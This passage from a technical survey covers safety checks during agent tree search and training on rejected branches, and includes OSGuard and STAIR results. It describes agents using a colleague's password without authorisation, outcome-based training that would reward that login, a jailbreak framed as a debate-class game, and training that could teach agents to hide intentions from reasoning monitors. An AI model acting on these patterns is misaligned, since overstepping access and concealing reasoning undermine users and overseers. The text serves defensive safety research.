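| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The enforced check improved safety for all four agents here, though two completed noticeably less. It also used about 6.3 times as many tokens. Optional advice lowered the safety score of two agents, and the agents asked for it in only 25% to 47% of tasks. On simulated household tasks, the enforced check raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it for the other three agents.

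Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions for the Qwen agent with irrelevant text, which raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered the completion score by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions instead, the agent scored 90.1 on safety and 13.7 on completion. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so its safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

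Better information about a single step didn't solve the problem either. When the check used each action's actual result in a separate copy of the environment, the Qwen agent scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion, slightly worse than with ordinary predictions. Some violations came later in the run. In the report example, a sandbox test could confirm that opening the old messages damages nothing, but the agent might still use the password two steps later. Predicting further ahead is difficult too. Several of the models Zhao and colleagues tested missed many more risks beyond the next action.

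### OSGuard's three proposals

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested a block-and-revise loop on harmless requests that an agent could fulfil by safe or unsafe means. They took 40 desktop tasks that the agent could already complete and changed the surroundings to create 45 new tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also contains other history the agent should keep. Deleting all the history would satisfy the request but also destroy data that the user never mentioned.

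Before each action, a guard model reads the instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, then labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it gives a short reason and the agent proposes another from the same state. After three blocked proposals, the run ends and counts as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the guard.

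| Result | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed unsafely | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Ended after three blocked proposals | – | 4.4% |

With 45 tasks, these percentages reflect changes in a few runs. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it. The other 15 unsafe runs stayed unsafe.

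A revision loop can only correct violations that the guard detects. On 324 actions labelled by people, this guard chose the right label 79.9% of the time, but only half the time on the actions from the modified tasks. The guard also doesn't read the earlier steps, so it could not distinguish the final download in Plan B from the one in Plan C.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a plan has 20 acceptable steps and the check wrongly flags each with a probability of 5%. If the search prunes a branch at the first flag, the plan survives with probability

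0.95²⁰ = 0.36

If the agent can make three acceptable proposals at each step, and the check judges them independently, the search loses the branch only when the check flags all three. The probability of survival is then

(1 − 0.05³)²⁰ = 0.9975

A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic. Chen and colleagues tested four guards on labelled steps from web tasks and found rates between 2.5% and 6.2%.

| False alarms per step | Plan survives with one proposal | Plan survives with three independent proposals |
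|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 60% | 99.97% |
| 5% | 36% | 99.75% |
| 6.2% | 28% | 99.5% |

But the three judgements are unlikely to be independent, because the proposals come from the same agent in the same state, and the same scorer evaluates them with the same history. If the scorer has mistaken an approved shared account for a stolen one, it will probably flag every proposal that uses the account. Mou and colleagues observed judges that flag harmless actions whenever the record contains a prompt injection, and such judges would flag all three proposals.

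Even a small rate of shared errors removes most of the benefit of revising. Suppose that at 2% of steps the scorer would flag anything the agent could reasonably propose, and that its other errors are independent. A 20-step plan then has about a 0.98²⁰ = 0.67 probability of surviving, however many revisions the search allows.

OSGuard provides weak evidence of this. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 5%, three blocks in a row should end about one clean 20-step run in 400. The guard halted one of the 28 runs that had been safe without it. One case isn't conclusive, and the guard may have a higher false-alarm rate on these tasks, or the agent's revised proposals may have been unsafe.

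When errors are shared, a different scorer or a person is likely to help more than another proposal from the agent. The harm from the remaining false alarms depends on the other branches. If the search wrongly prunes Plan C, it still has Plan A, and the chance of getting the report falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Each additional proposal also gives the scorer another chance to miss a real violation.

### Pruning early or late

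Early pruning removes more of the tree. With five branches from each state and a depth of five, there are 3,905 states below the root. Pruning one state at the first level removes 781 of them, while pruning one at the fourth level removes only 6. Pruning a good state by mistake is therefore worse early in the search, since a mistake at the first level discards 625 of the 3,125 complete branches, compared with one at the last level.

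Few searches explore such a tree in full. When a search is limited to twenty states, as in Koh and colleagues' system, pruning a branch early mostly frees the budget for other branches. Koh and colleagues also tested the opposite extreme, letting an agent finish several separate attempts and then picking the one with the best score. On 200 tasks, this method levelled off at a success rate of about 30% after seven attempts, while tree search reached 37%. They add that this method makes destructive actions harder to prevent, because the agent has to finish each attempt before the scorer can compare them.

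*PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how often pruning removes a branch that the search needed. In one example, the goal is to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. Dividing 8 by 8 leaves 4, 7 and 1, which give the answer as 4 × (7 − 1). But if a scorer gives this step 76 points and two dead ends 82 and 80, a search that keeps only the two highest-scoring steps loses the solution.

Averaging several scores for each candidate doesn't reliably improve pruning. Qian and colleagues had a language model guide the search for the shortest round trip through 50 cities, and looked at points where the best next city was not the nearest. Keeping only the top four candidates removed the best continuation in 57.5% of cases with one score per candidate, and in 64.4% with an average of sixteen scores. Averaging reduced the random variation in the scores but not the systematic error. Pruning removed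 the best route at one or more of the points examined in all 24 problems.

Their remedy is to prune by the gap between scores instead of by rank. They first run the search without the new rule on practice tasks and measure how far the best surviving route to a solution lags behind the top score. From these gaps they derive a margin τ, and the search then keeps a candidate a if

highest score − score(a) ≤ τ

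In the puzzle, any margin of at least 6 keeps the right step. This reduced model requests by 6% to 9% on average across three kinds of task and five search methods. Task scores rose by about 1.1 points with a budget of 100 requests, but showed no clear gain with 500.

This method suits scores for usefulness, but it would be a poor way to enforce a prohibition because it never removes the highest-scoring candidate. If every proposed step were a violation, the mildest would still pass. A check on means therefore needs an absolute limit, though developers could use practice tasks to measure how many good plans a given limit rules out.

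How early the search should prune also depends on how clearly a step shows what the agent is going to do. When the agent opens the colleague's old messages, it may be looking for the password or for a link to the report that the colleague meant to share. If seven of ten simulated completions go on to use the password, pruning there also discards the other three. If reading the messages is itself permitted, the search can lower the branch's rank and let the simulation continue. Once the agent proposes logging in with the password, nothing later can make the branch acceptable, so the search should prune it at that step.

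## Turning rejected branches into training examples

When the search prunes the login in Plan B and the agent asks the colleague for access instead, the search produces a preference pair, made up of a state, a rejected action and a better action from the same state. Training on such pairs should make the agent less likely to propose a forbidden login, even when it acts without a search.

### The loss for one pair

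| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| State | The user's request, with the colleague's old message and password on the screen |
| Chosen action | Send the colleague a message asking for access to the report |
| Rejected action | Log in with the colleague's username and password |
| Reason | Violation: nobody has authorised the agent to use this account |

The loss uses the first three rows, and the developer needs the fourth to decide whether the pair belongs in the training data. Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, trained web agents on pairs from a tree search and applied the DPO loss to single steps:

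L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(c|s) / π_ref(c|s) ) − log( π(r|s) / π_ref(r|s) ) ] )

Here s is the state, c is the chosen action and r is the rejected one. π(c|s) is the probability that the model in training gives to the chosen action, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. π_ref(c|s) is the same probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the training. The first logarithm inside the bracket measures how much more likely the chosen action has become, and the second does the same for the rejected action. Both are in nats, and a rise of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72.

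The term in square brackets is the change in the chosen action's log-probability minus the change in the rejected action's. β scales this difference, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that number, so it is small when the number is close to 1. Before training, the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training raises the log-probability of asking by 1 nat and lowers that of logging in by 2 nats. The bracket is then 3, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to −log σ(0.3) = 0.554.

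A small β lets the model move far from the reference. At β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.1 only when the bracket reaches about 22.5, where the odds of asking over logging in have grown by a factor of several billion. At β = 1, a bracket of 2.25 is enough, and the odds have grown by a factor of about 10.

### Outcomes alone would favour the password

B succeeds with probability 0.95 and C with probability 0.80. A developer who marks the action with the better expected result as chosen would therefore reverse the pair and train the agent to log in with the password.

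Existing methods would do this automatically. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) pairs the highest-value step branching from a state with the lowest-value one. From the three plans, this rule makes one pair, with B chosen and A rejected, and leaves out C. Putta and colleagues instead pair any two explored actions whose values differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the plans give three pairs (B over A, B over C, and C over A), and the login is chosen in two of them and rejected in none.

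Putta and colleagues also adapt a theorem that predicts where such training leads. If the preferences follow the differences in value, and training finds the best possible solution, the agent ends up with

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · exp( Q(s,a) / β )

where Q(s,a) is the value of action a in state s. At β = 0.1, B's lead of 0.15 multiplies its odds against C by e¹·⁵, or about 4.5. An agent that had picked the two equally often would log in with the password more than four times as often as it asked.

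A penalty that is large enough for search can still be too small for training, because search only has to rank the best plan first, but training requires the right order in every pair. With a penalty of 0.20, B scores 0.75, so the search picks C at 0.80. But B still scores more than A's 0.60, and a pair made from those two would mark the login as chosen. The penalty has to exceed 0.35 to put B below A.

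It is safer to require the chosen action to be acceptable, whatever its score. Plans A and C are then both preferred over B because of B's violation, and C is preferred over A because it is more likely to succeed.

### Reasons for rejecting a branch

| Why the search dropped the branch | What a pair would teach | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A check found a violation | Avoid this action even when it works | Reject it against any acceptable action |
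| It reached a bad result | This action is less useful | Reject it only against an acceptable action that did better |
| The search pruned it because of a predicted score | Whatever the scorer predicted | Play it to the end first, or leave it out |
| The search rarely visited it | Mostly what the model already thought unlikely | Leave it out, or give it little weight |

If developers mix these reasons, the loss treats C over A exactly like C over B, so the agent learns to avoid asking the supplier (A) in the same way as it learns to avoid using the password (B). On a later task where the colleague is unavailable, those two pairs don't help the agent choose between asking the supplier and logging in. A third pair that ranks A over B would help it choose.

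A failed branch can also contain good conduct. Suppose the colleague in Plan C refuses access, so the agent fails the task but rightly leaves the folder alone and tells the user. If a developer marks that branch as rejected, the agent may learn not to ask for access, or to ignore a refusal.

Branches without a result are even weaker evidence. *BranPO* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cut off the runs of question-answering agents just before the final answer and sampled 32 new continuations from each cut. At least one of the 32 was correct 10% to 25% more often than a single attempt was. Almost any agent would do better with 32 attempts, but the result does mean that many runs that ended badly were still recoverable near the end. If a search prunes such a run early and records it as a failure, that label is only a guess. A violation is different, because the check can reject it without waiting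 for the outcome.

Xie and colleagues use the number of visits to decide how far to trust a pair. They calculate

α = N(r) / ( N(c) + N(r) )

where N(c) and N(r) are the visits to the chosen and the rejected step. The loss then gives a weight of 1 − α to the pair as labelled and a weight of α to the same pair reversed. This makes sense when the search prefers good steps, because a chosen step with many more visits is probably better.

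The formula fails when the label comes from a judgement about means but the visits come from a search for success. In the earlier example of thirty rounds, B had twenty visits and C had five. If C is chosen and B rejected, α = 20/25 = 0.8, so 80% of the weight falls on the reversed pair and training favours B, the login. The formula also gives a label more weight when the rejected step has few visits. With five visits to the chosen step and one to the rejected step, α is only 0.17. But the search may have rarely visited the rejected step because the model gave it a low probability or because the budget ran out.

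For each rejected branch, the log should hold the state, the action, the reason, the version of the check that gave the verdict, the number of visits, and the result if there was one. If developers later find that the check wrongly flagged an approved shared account as stolen, they can remove the affected training pairs and train again. If the log held only the chosen and rejected text, they could not tell which pairs to remove.

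### What developers have gained from pairs

Most published work uses pairs to raise success rates. Xie and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on mathematics and science questions. They scored each step by combining the correctness of the final answer with the model's confidence in the step. After each batch of searches, they trained the model and used the updated version for the next batch. Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 80.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 28.9% to 32.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

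Training on pairs of whole answers worked about as well, scoring 79.7% on GSM8K and 32.9% on MATH. Xie and colleagues' best results, 81.8% and 34.7%, come from a version that also gave the search reference solutions. With these solutions, the accuracy of the training labels rose from 81.2% to 97.9%. No reference solution exists for whether an agent may use a particular account, so the version without them better indicates what training on pairs that compare means could achieve.

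Training also worked better when each round of search used the latest version of the model. The model then scored 76.4% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compared with 70.8% when all the pairs came from the original model.

Putta and colleagues tested their method on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking website, with an agent based on Llama 3 70B. They built the pairs in the last row using both the success rates from the search and a second copy of the model, which ranked the proposed actions by how useful they were for the task.

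| Training | Bookings completed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| Successful runs only | 67.2% |
| Then pairs of whole runs | 71.8% |
| Then pairs of single actions, by success | 75.2% |
| Then pairs of single actions, by success and usefulness | 81.7% |

The last three versions each started from the model in the second row. GPT-4V used the final screen and the list of actions to judge whether a booking was correct. On WebShop, where tasks take about half as many steps, training on pairs of single actions beat training on pairs of whole runs by only 0.9 percentage points. Because the search acts on a live site, collecting examples of forbidden actions this way would mean taking those actions.

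The gains from pairs were smaller for a method that already made good use of successful branches. In *FastMCTS*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-7B on correct solutions from a tree search, then on pairs of branches with different success rates. The second stage raised the average over eight English mathematics tests from 55.6% to 56.6%. On two Chinese tests, one score stayed at 62.3% and the other rose from 89.3% to 89.8%.

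Some newer methods compare branches without storing pairs. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) sample runs that share their first steps, then make the runs that do better than average more likely and the rest less likely. They compare each run both with its own tree and with all the trees for the same question. On questions that need several searches, Qwen2.5-3B trained this way gave exactly the right answer 36.8% of the time, compared with 31.8% when it trained on separate runs with the same budget. Training collapsed when each tree had few branches and runs were compared only within their own tree.

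Ji and colleagues prove that, if every run either succeeds or fails, the comparison within a tree updates the model in the same direction as step-level DPO and differs only in strength. In their derivation, the strength is proportional to p · (1 − p), where p is the probability of success from the shared state. If developers counted a violation as a failure, this factor would be 0.25 when the agent committed the violation in half its continuations, and about 0.01 when it did so in one in a hundred. Such training would reduce a common violation quickly but have little effect once the violation became rare. A stored pair can still help with a rare violation, because the developer can train on it again without waiting for the agent to repeat the mistake.

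BranPO backs up from the end of a finished run, samples new continuations, and keeps only those with the opposite result from the original run. It averaged an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, of 53.2 on four sets of questions, compared with 48.1 for the method of Ji and colleagues and 48.7 for the best earlier method in the comparison.

For the quarterly report, BranPO's rule would mostly produce training pairs that favor the wrong branch. Suppose the agent tries B and C once each from the same state. In 77% of cases both succeed or both fail, so the rule discards them. B succeeds and C fails in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. The rule therefore labels B, the login, as the better branch in about 83% of the remaining pairs.

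None of these five methods rates whether a step is permitted. FastMCTS comes closest, since it also uses a language model to check the intermediate steps and remove solutions whose answers were guessed, but this checks only correctness. STAIR does judge more than success, because it searches with a safety score, and it trains on its own branches.

### Pairs from a guardrail's verdicts

A check on means can supply the labels directly. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes this for a web agent whose guardrail passes or fails each step. The code groups the logged steps by web address, page content and goal. Within each group, it pairs every passing action with every failing one, so three passing and four failing actions give twelve pairs.

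Verma places this stage before reinforcement learning on task success, which might otherwise teach the agent to violate a guardrail to complete a few more tasks. The book gives no measured result for the stage, but the agent's pass rate with the guardrail must have risen before training moves on. In the worked example, the agent sets a priority field to "Low" when the user wanted "High", which is a mistake rather than a violation. The method would work the same way for the password if the guardrail checked permission.

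Verma argues strongly for pairing single steps, because most steps in a failed run are fine and training on a pair of whole runs lowers the probability of all of them. In Plan B, this would make the model less likely to check that it downloaded the right file. The OpenTable results support the argument, at 75.2% for single actions and 71.8% for whole runs, but the mathematics results of Xie and colleagues are mixed.

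The grouping has a weakness when the violation is in the history. The final download looks the same in Plans B and C, but a guardrail that reads the history would fail Plan B and pass Plan C. The code would then make a pair whose chosen and rejected actions are identical. The bracket in the loss stays at 0 whatever the model does, so the agent learns nothing from the pair.

Developers could require the same history as well as the same page, but two separate runs rarely match that closely. In a search tree, actions that branch from the same node share everything that came before.

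### False alarms in the training data

A scorer with a low error rate can still produce bad training data when violations are rare. TS-Guard, the trained judge of single actions, caught 89% of the unsafe AgentDojo calls discussed earlier and flagged 7% of the safe ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 500 of them are violations. At those rates, the judge would flag 445 violations and 665 acceptable actions, so about 60% of the rejected examples would be acceptable.

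In training, each of those false alarms also makes similar actions less likely on other tasks. If the judge mistakes approved shared accounts for stolen ones, the agent may stop using shared accounts. The error is then harder to find, because the agent no longer proposes the action, so no new cases appear in the log.

Giving some weight to the reversed pair helps with random errors, but not with an error that the judge makes every time. A second check before training is more useful, and it can be slow and expensive because no agent is waiting for the answer. If a second judge had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 396 of the 445 violations and only 47 of the 665 false alarms, so about 11% of the confirmed examples would be wrong. Judges that tend to make the same mistakes would do worse, so a person should read at least a sample of the rejected steps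 for each kind of violation.

Missed violations do disproportionate damage. If the judge passes the login, the developer has two apparently acceptable actions and chooses between them by outcome. The login has the better outcome, so it becomes a positive example.

### When the chosen action becomes less likely too

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected actions. It can therefore fall while the chosen action becomes less likely, if the rejected action's log-probability falls further. Suppose the chosen action's log-probability falls by 1 nat and the rejected action's by 4. The difference is −1 − (−4) = 3, so at β = 0.1 the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.554, as it did when the chosen action became more likely.

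The effect on the agent is very different. Suppose it initially asks the colleague with probability 0.30 and uses the password with probability 0.50.

| | Ask the colleague | Use the password | Anything else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Chosen up 1 nat, rejected down 2 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.554 |
| Chosen down 1 nat, rejected down 4 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.554 |

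In the last row, the agent has almost stopped using the password, but it also asks the colleague much less. Most of the probability has moved to actions that are not in the pair. Some may be harmless, such as asking the supplier, while others may be new violations, such as resetting the colleague's password.

This would not happen if the model had a separate adjustable number for each action, since a small training step would then make the chosen action more likely and the rejected one less likely. But a language model uses the same parameters for both. The two actions concern the same colleague and folder, so a change that makes one less likely can easily make the other less likely too.

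Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the effect to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly, and removing those pairs reduced it. Ren and Sutherland (2025) found in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that when training pushes down an answer that is already unlikely, much of the probability goes to whichever answer was already most likely.

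These findings complicate training on pairs from a search tree. Two actions from the same state that differ only in whether they are permitted isolate the distinction the model should learn, but they may also be similar enough to cause the problem. Removing every similar pair would remove some of the most informative ones.

A common remedy adds a second term to the loss:

L_total = L + λ · ( −log π(c|s) )

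The extra term rises by λ when the chosen action's log-probability falls by 1 nat. In the example, the DPO loss falls by 0.139, so any λ above 0.139 makes the total loss higher than before training and removes the incentive for this change. Developers should also track the probabilities of both actions during training, because they cannot distinguish the last two rows of the table by the loss alone. Testing the agent on new tasks would show which other actions have become more likely.

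### Training on accepted branches only

Developers can avoid this problem by discarding the rejected branches and training the agent to imitate the accepted ones. The loss for a step is then −log π(c|s), which falls only when the chosen action c becomes more likely. The login becomes less likely only indirectly, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If the probability of asking rises from 0.30 to 0.60 and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the probability of the login falls from 0.50 to 0.29.

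On OpenTable, training on 600 successful runs accounted for 48.6 of the 63.1 percentage points that the agent gained. On WebShop, the same training raised the success rate only from 28.6% to 31.3%, while training on pairs of whole runs raised it to 40.6% according to the text of *Agent Q*, or 37.5% according to a figure caption. Rejected branches therefore improve results beyond what imitation achieves, but the amount varies a lot between tasks.

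False alarms also do less harm with imitation. A branch that the scorer wrongly rejects is missing from the data, but training does not actively push the agent away from it. But if the scorer rejects every use of a shared account, the agent has no examples of using one properly.

Violations that the judge misses still get into the training data. Suppose the agent tries B and C equally often, and developers keep only the runs that succeed and pass a judge with the error rates used above. They keep 0.95 × 0.11 = 10% of the runs with B and 0.80 × 0.93 = 74% of those with C. About 12% of the runs they keep would use the password, compared with 54% if they had selected for success alone.

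A cautious developer could therefore train on accepted branches first, see which violations the agent still proposes, and then add pairs of accepted and rejected branches for those violations. This needs far fewer rejected examples, so a person may be able to check all of them.

### Training a scorer instead of the agent

Developers can also use rejected branches to train the step scorer, leaving the agent unchanged. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected preference pairs with Monte Carlo tree search and trained a second language model on them with step-level DPO. When the agent proposes several actions, this model ranks them and the agent takes the highest-ranked one. The model roughly doubled a small agent's performance on WebShop and also worked with other agents. Its training pairs came from estimates of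 success, so it would rank the login highly. Developers could instead train the same kind of model on verdicts about permission.

With a separate scorer, developers can use an agent whose parameters they cannot change. They can also replace the scorer if its training data turns out to be wrong, whereas removing a bad lesson from the agent means retraining it from an earlier version. But the agent still proposes the login every time, and anyone who runs it without the scorer gets no protection.

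The falling probabilities can also affect a scorer. DPO defines a score for each action, β · log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ). In the bad case above, asking the colleague scores −0.1 and the login scores −0.4, so the scorer ranks them correctly even though both have become less likely. But if the remaining probability had gone to a single third action, that action would score about +0.15, and the search would rank it above both. A test that compares only the two actions in each training pair would miss this error.

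### Whether to include written reasoning

Many agents write down a thought before each action, such as "The old message contains a password that would open the folder." A developer must decide whether to include that thought in the rejected half of a pair or only the login that follows. Putta and colleagues include the thought. They treat a step as a thought, an action and a short explanation, and add up the log-probabilities of all three. Unlike some earlier work, they do not give the reasoning less weight. Verma's code uses only the text of the action.

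A thought is usually much longer than an action, so it can dominate the loss. Suppose the rejected thought has 200 tokens and the login has 15, and training lowers the log-probability of each token by 0.02 nats. The log-probability of the thought then falls by 4 nats, and that of the login by only 0.3. The loss drops considerably, but the probability that the agent logs in after having that thought falls by only 26%, so the agent could learn to stop writing about the password while still using it.

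Penalising an agent's written reasoning during training is a problem for monitors that read it. OpenAI's stated practice is to avoid doing this, because a model under that pressure may hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. Developers can also grade reasoning by accident, and in 2026 OpenAI published an analysis of such cases in its own training. Preference pairs make this accident easy, because a developer only has to copy a complete rejected branch, including its reasoning, into the training data.

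Developers can compute the loss on only the action's tokens and treat the thought as part of the state. Ideally, the chosen and rejected actions follow the same thought. For example, after the agent notices the password, the chosen action is to ask the colleague and the rejected action is to log in. This pair teaches the agent what to do after noticing the password, without teaching it not to mention the password. Training may still change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both thoughts and actions, so developers should check whether the agent continues to mention such options.

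The choice of pairs can penalise reasoning even if the loss does not. If the scorer reads the agent's reasoning and recognises a violation more easily when the agent describes it openly, runs with candid reasoning will be rejected more often, and runs that hide the same violation will more often pass and become chosen examples. To avoid this, the scorer that labels the training data should read the actions, tool results and access rights, and leave the reasoning to a separate monitor whose verdicts are not used in training. Such a scorer will miss some violations that only the reasoning reveals, such as a polite message that the agent wrote to mislead the colleague.

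## STAIR, a system that searches with a safety score and trains on its own branches

*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines both parts of the method. A language model searches over its own reasoning with a reward for safety as well as helpfulness, then trains on pairs of steps from the search trees. The system is for chat models, which answer questions and take no actions, so the harm to avoid is a harmful answer. The main threat is a jailbreak, a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that the model complies.

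Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests immediately. Zhang and colleagues argue that a jailbreak only has to get past the first few words of the refusal, after which the model is likely to comply. In one of their examples, a model refuses to help build a bot that spreads hate speech. The jailbreak describes the bot as part of a game for a debate class and tells the model to begin with an agreeable phrase. A model trained with ordinary DPO begins that way and writes the instructions, while the STAIR model analyses how people could misuse the program and then refuses.

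### From a prompt to a tree of reasoning steps

The first stage teaches the model to reason in separate steps. GPT-4o writes step-by-step answers to 10,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 ordinary ones. Each step has a title, with markers at its start and end, and a final block contains the answer, which for a harmful prompt is a short refusal. Zhang and colleagues remove badly formatted and unsafe answers, then fine-tune the model on the just under 20,000 examples that remain. The search later uses the markers to find where one step ends and the next begins.

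In the second stage, the model runs a Monte Carlo tree search on each prompt. The prompt is the root, and each node adds one reasoning step. At a node it has visited before, the search samples four possible next steps and picks one at random. The model continues from there to a final answer, and the search averages that answer's reward into the value of every node on the path. The search chooses between nodes using a version of the UCT rule with an exploration weight of 1.5.

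The search runs for 200 iterations on each prompt. Each round of training uses about 10,000 prompts, so the model has to complete about two million answers per round to produce the training data.

### One reward for two ratings

The model also rates its own answers. It reads the prompt and the final answer, gives a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5, and labels the answer as safe or unsafe. Rescaling these ratings gives a helpfulness score H and a safety score S, each from −1 to 1. The reward is

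R = S·H + 2S

Zhang and colleagues required this reward to have three properties:

- Every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one.
- Greater helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one, because detailed help with a harmful act is worse than vague help.
- For some fixed safety score, differences in reward equal differences in helpfulness, and for some fixed helpfulness score, they equal differences in safety.

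| Final answer | S | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe but unhelpful | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unsafe and vague | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unsafe and detailed | −1 | 1 | −3 |

The properties are easier to check with the formula written as R = S·(H + 2). Since H + 2 lies between 1 and 3, R always has the same sign as S, so safe answers score above zero and unsafe ones below it. Raising H by one point changes R by S, which gives the second property. For the third, S = 1 gives R = H + 2, so the search ranks safe answers by helpfulness alone, and H = −1 gives R = S.

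Zhang and colleagues also prove which other rewards would work. If the effect of helpfulness on the reward depends only on S, the second and third properties hold exactly when

R = F(S)·H + S − C₂·F(S) + c

Here F is a continuous function such that F(S) has the same sign as S and equals 1 at some fixed safety score, C₂ is the helpfulness score at which only safety matters, and c is a constant. Choosing F(S) = S, C₂ = −1 and c = 0 gives the formula STAIR uses. This choice also satisfies the first property, which doesn't follow from the other two.

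Because the model labels each answer as safe or unsafe, S is always 1 or −1, and every safe answer scores at least 2 points higher than every unsafe one. A graded safety rating would give less protection. An answer with S = 0.1 and H = −1 would score 0.1, and one with S = −0.1 and H = −1 would score −0.1. The order is still right, but a small rating error could reverse it.

### What averaging does to the priority of safety

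Safe final answers always score higher than unsafe ones, but the search and the training data rely on the values of steps, which are averages. Suppose that 90% of the completions from one step are safe and helpful (R = 3) and 10% are harmful and detailed (R = −3). The step's value is

0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · (−3) = 2.4

Another step always leads to a safe, moderately helpful answer, with H = 0 and R = 2. The search ranks the first step higher, and training may mark it as chosen, although it leads to harm one time in ten.

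If a fraction p of the first step's completions is harmful, that step's value is 3 − 6p. This is higher than the second step's value when p is below 1/6, or about 17%, and higher than the value of a step that always leads to a safe but unhelpful answer (R = 1) when p is below 1/3.

A harsher score for harmful answers would only move these limits. For the first step to rank below the second, a harmful answer would have to score below −7 if 10% of completions were harmful, and below −97 if 1% were. The average therefore works like a fixed penalty on expected harm. To restore the priority of safety, the search could record the share of unsafe completions at each node and compare steps by that share first. But with few completions per step, random differences in the share would often determine which step is chosen.

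Later steps in the tree may limit the damage. Where safe and harmful answers diverge, the search can form another pair that rejects the harmful continuation. The model may then learn to take the first step but avoid the continuation that made it dangerous. However, the UCT rule visits good continuations more often than bad ones, so if 10% of the answers in the tree are harmful, the model might produce harmful answers more often than that when it runs without the search.

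### Pairs of sibling steps and three rounds of training

After the search, two steps with the same parent become a preference pair if the difference between their values exceeds one threshold and the better value exceeds another. Zhang and colleagues adjust both thresholds to get the amount of data they want. The second threshold limits the averaging problem, because a step with many harmful completions can't have a high value. If the second threshold were 2, for example, at most a quarter of a chosen step's completions could be harmful, since even a vague unsafe answer scores −1.

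The values don't show why a step was worse, so the worse step in a pair may be either unhelpful or harmful. A step with a value of 2.8 can form a pair with a sibling at 1 that leads only to unhelpful refusals, or with a sibling at −3 that leads only to detailed harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues train on these pairs with step-level DPO and an imitation loss on the chosen steps, weighted at 0.2. They include the imitation loss to preserve the step format, but it also penalizes making the chosen steps less likely. The updated model then runs the search, rates its own answers and produces the pairs for the next round. Each of the three rounds uses 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary prompts. The second round adds 1,000 jailbreak prompts and the third adds 2,000.

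The same trees also supply data for a process reward model, which scores partial and complete answers. Its training pairs must come from the same depth of a tree but don't need the same parent, and some compare complete answers. There are about 70,000 pairs in all. The loss for each pair is

−log σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

where r is the score the model gives. When a user asks a question, the chat model can write several complete answers and return the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N. Alternatively, it can use beam search, extending several partial answers one step at a time and keeping only those with the highest scores. Both cost far less than running 200 iterations of tree search for every question.

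### Gains, losses and ablations

The main safety test is StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. A score of 1 means the model gave no harmful help. The scores below are averages over two jailbreak methods, with GPT-4o as the judge. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4. InfoFlow tests awareness of privacy, AdvGLUE tests robustness to misleading changes in wording, and HHH tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

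| Llama-3.1-8B | StrongReject | AlpacaEval | InfoFlow | AdvGLUE | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.41 | 25.6% | 0.42 | 58.3% | 82.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.65 | 31.2% | 0.79 | 70.6% | 83.1% |
| After round 1 | 0.70 | 34.5% | 0.80 | 65.9% | 84.5% |
| After round 2 | 0.80 | 36.2% | 0.77 | 69.4% | 87.1% |
| After round 3 | 0.88 | 38.7% | 0.74 | 69.2% | 85.7% |

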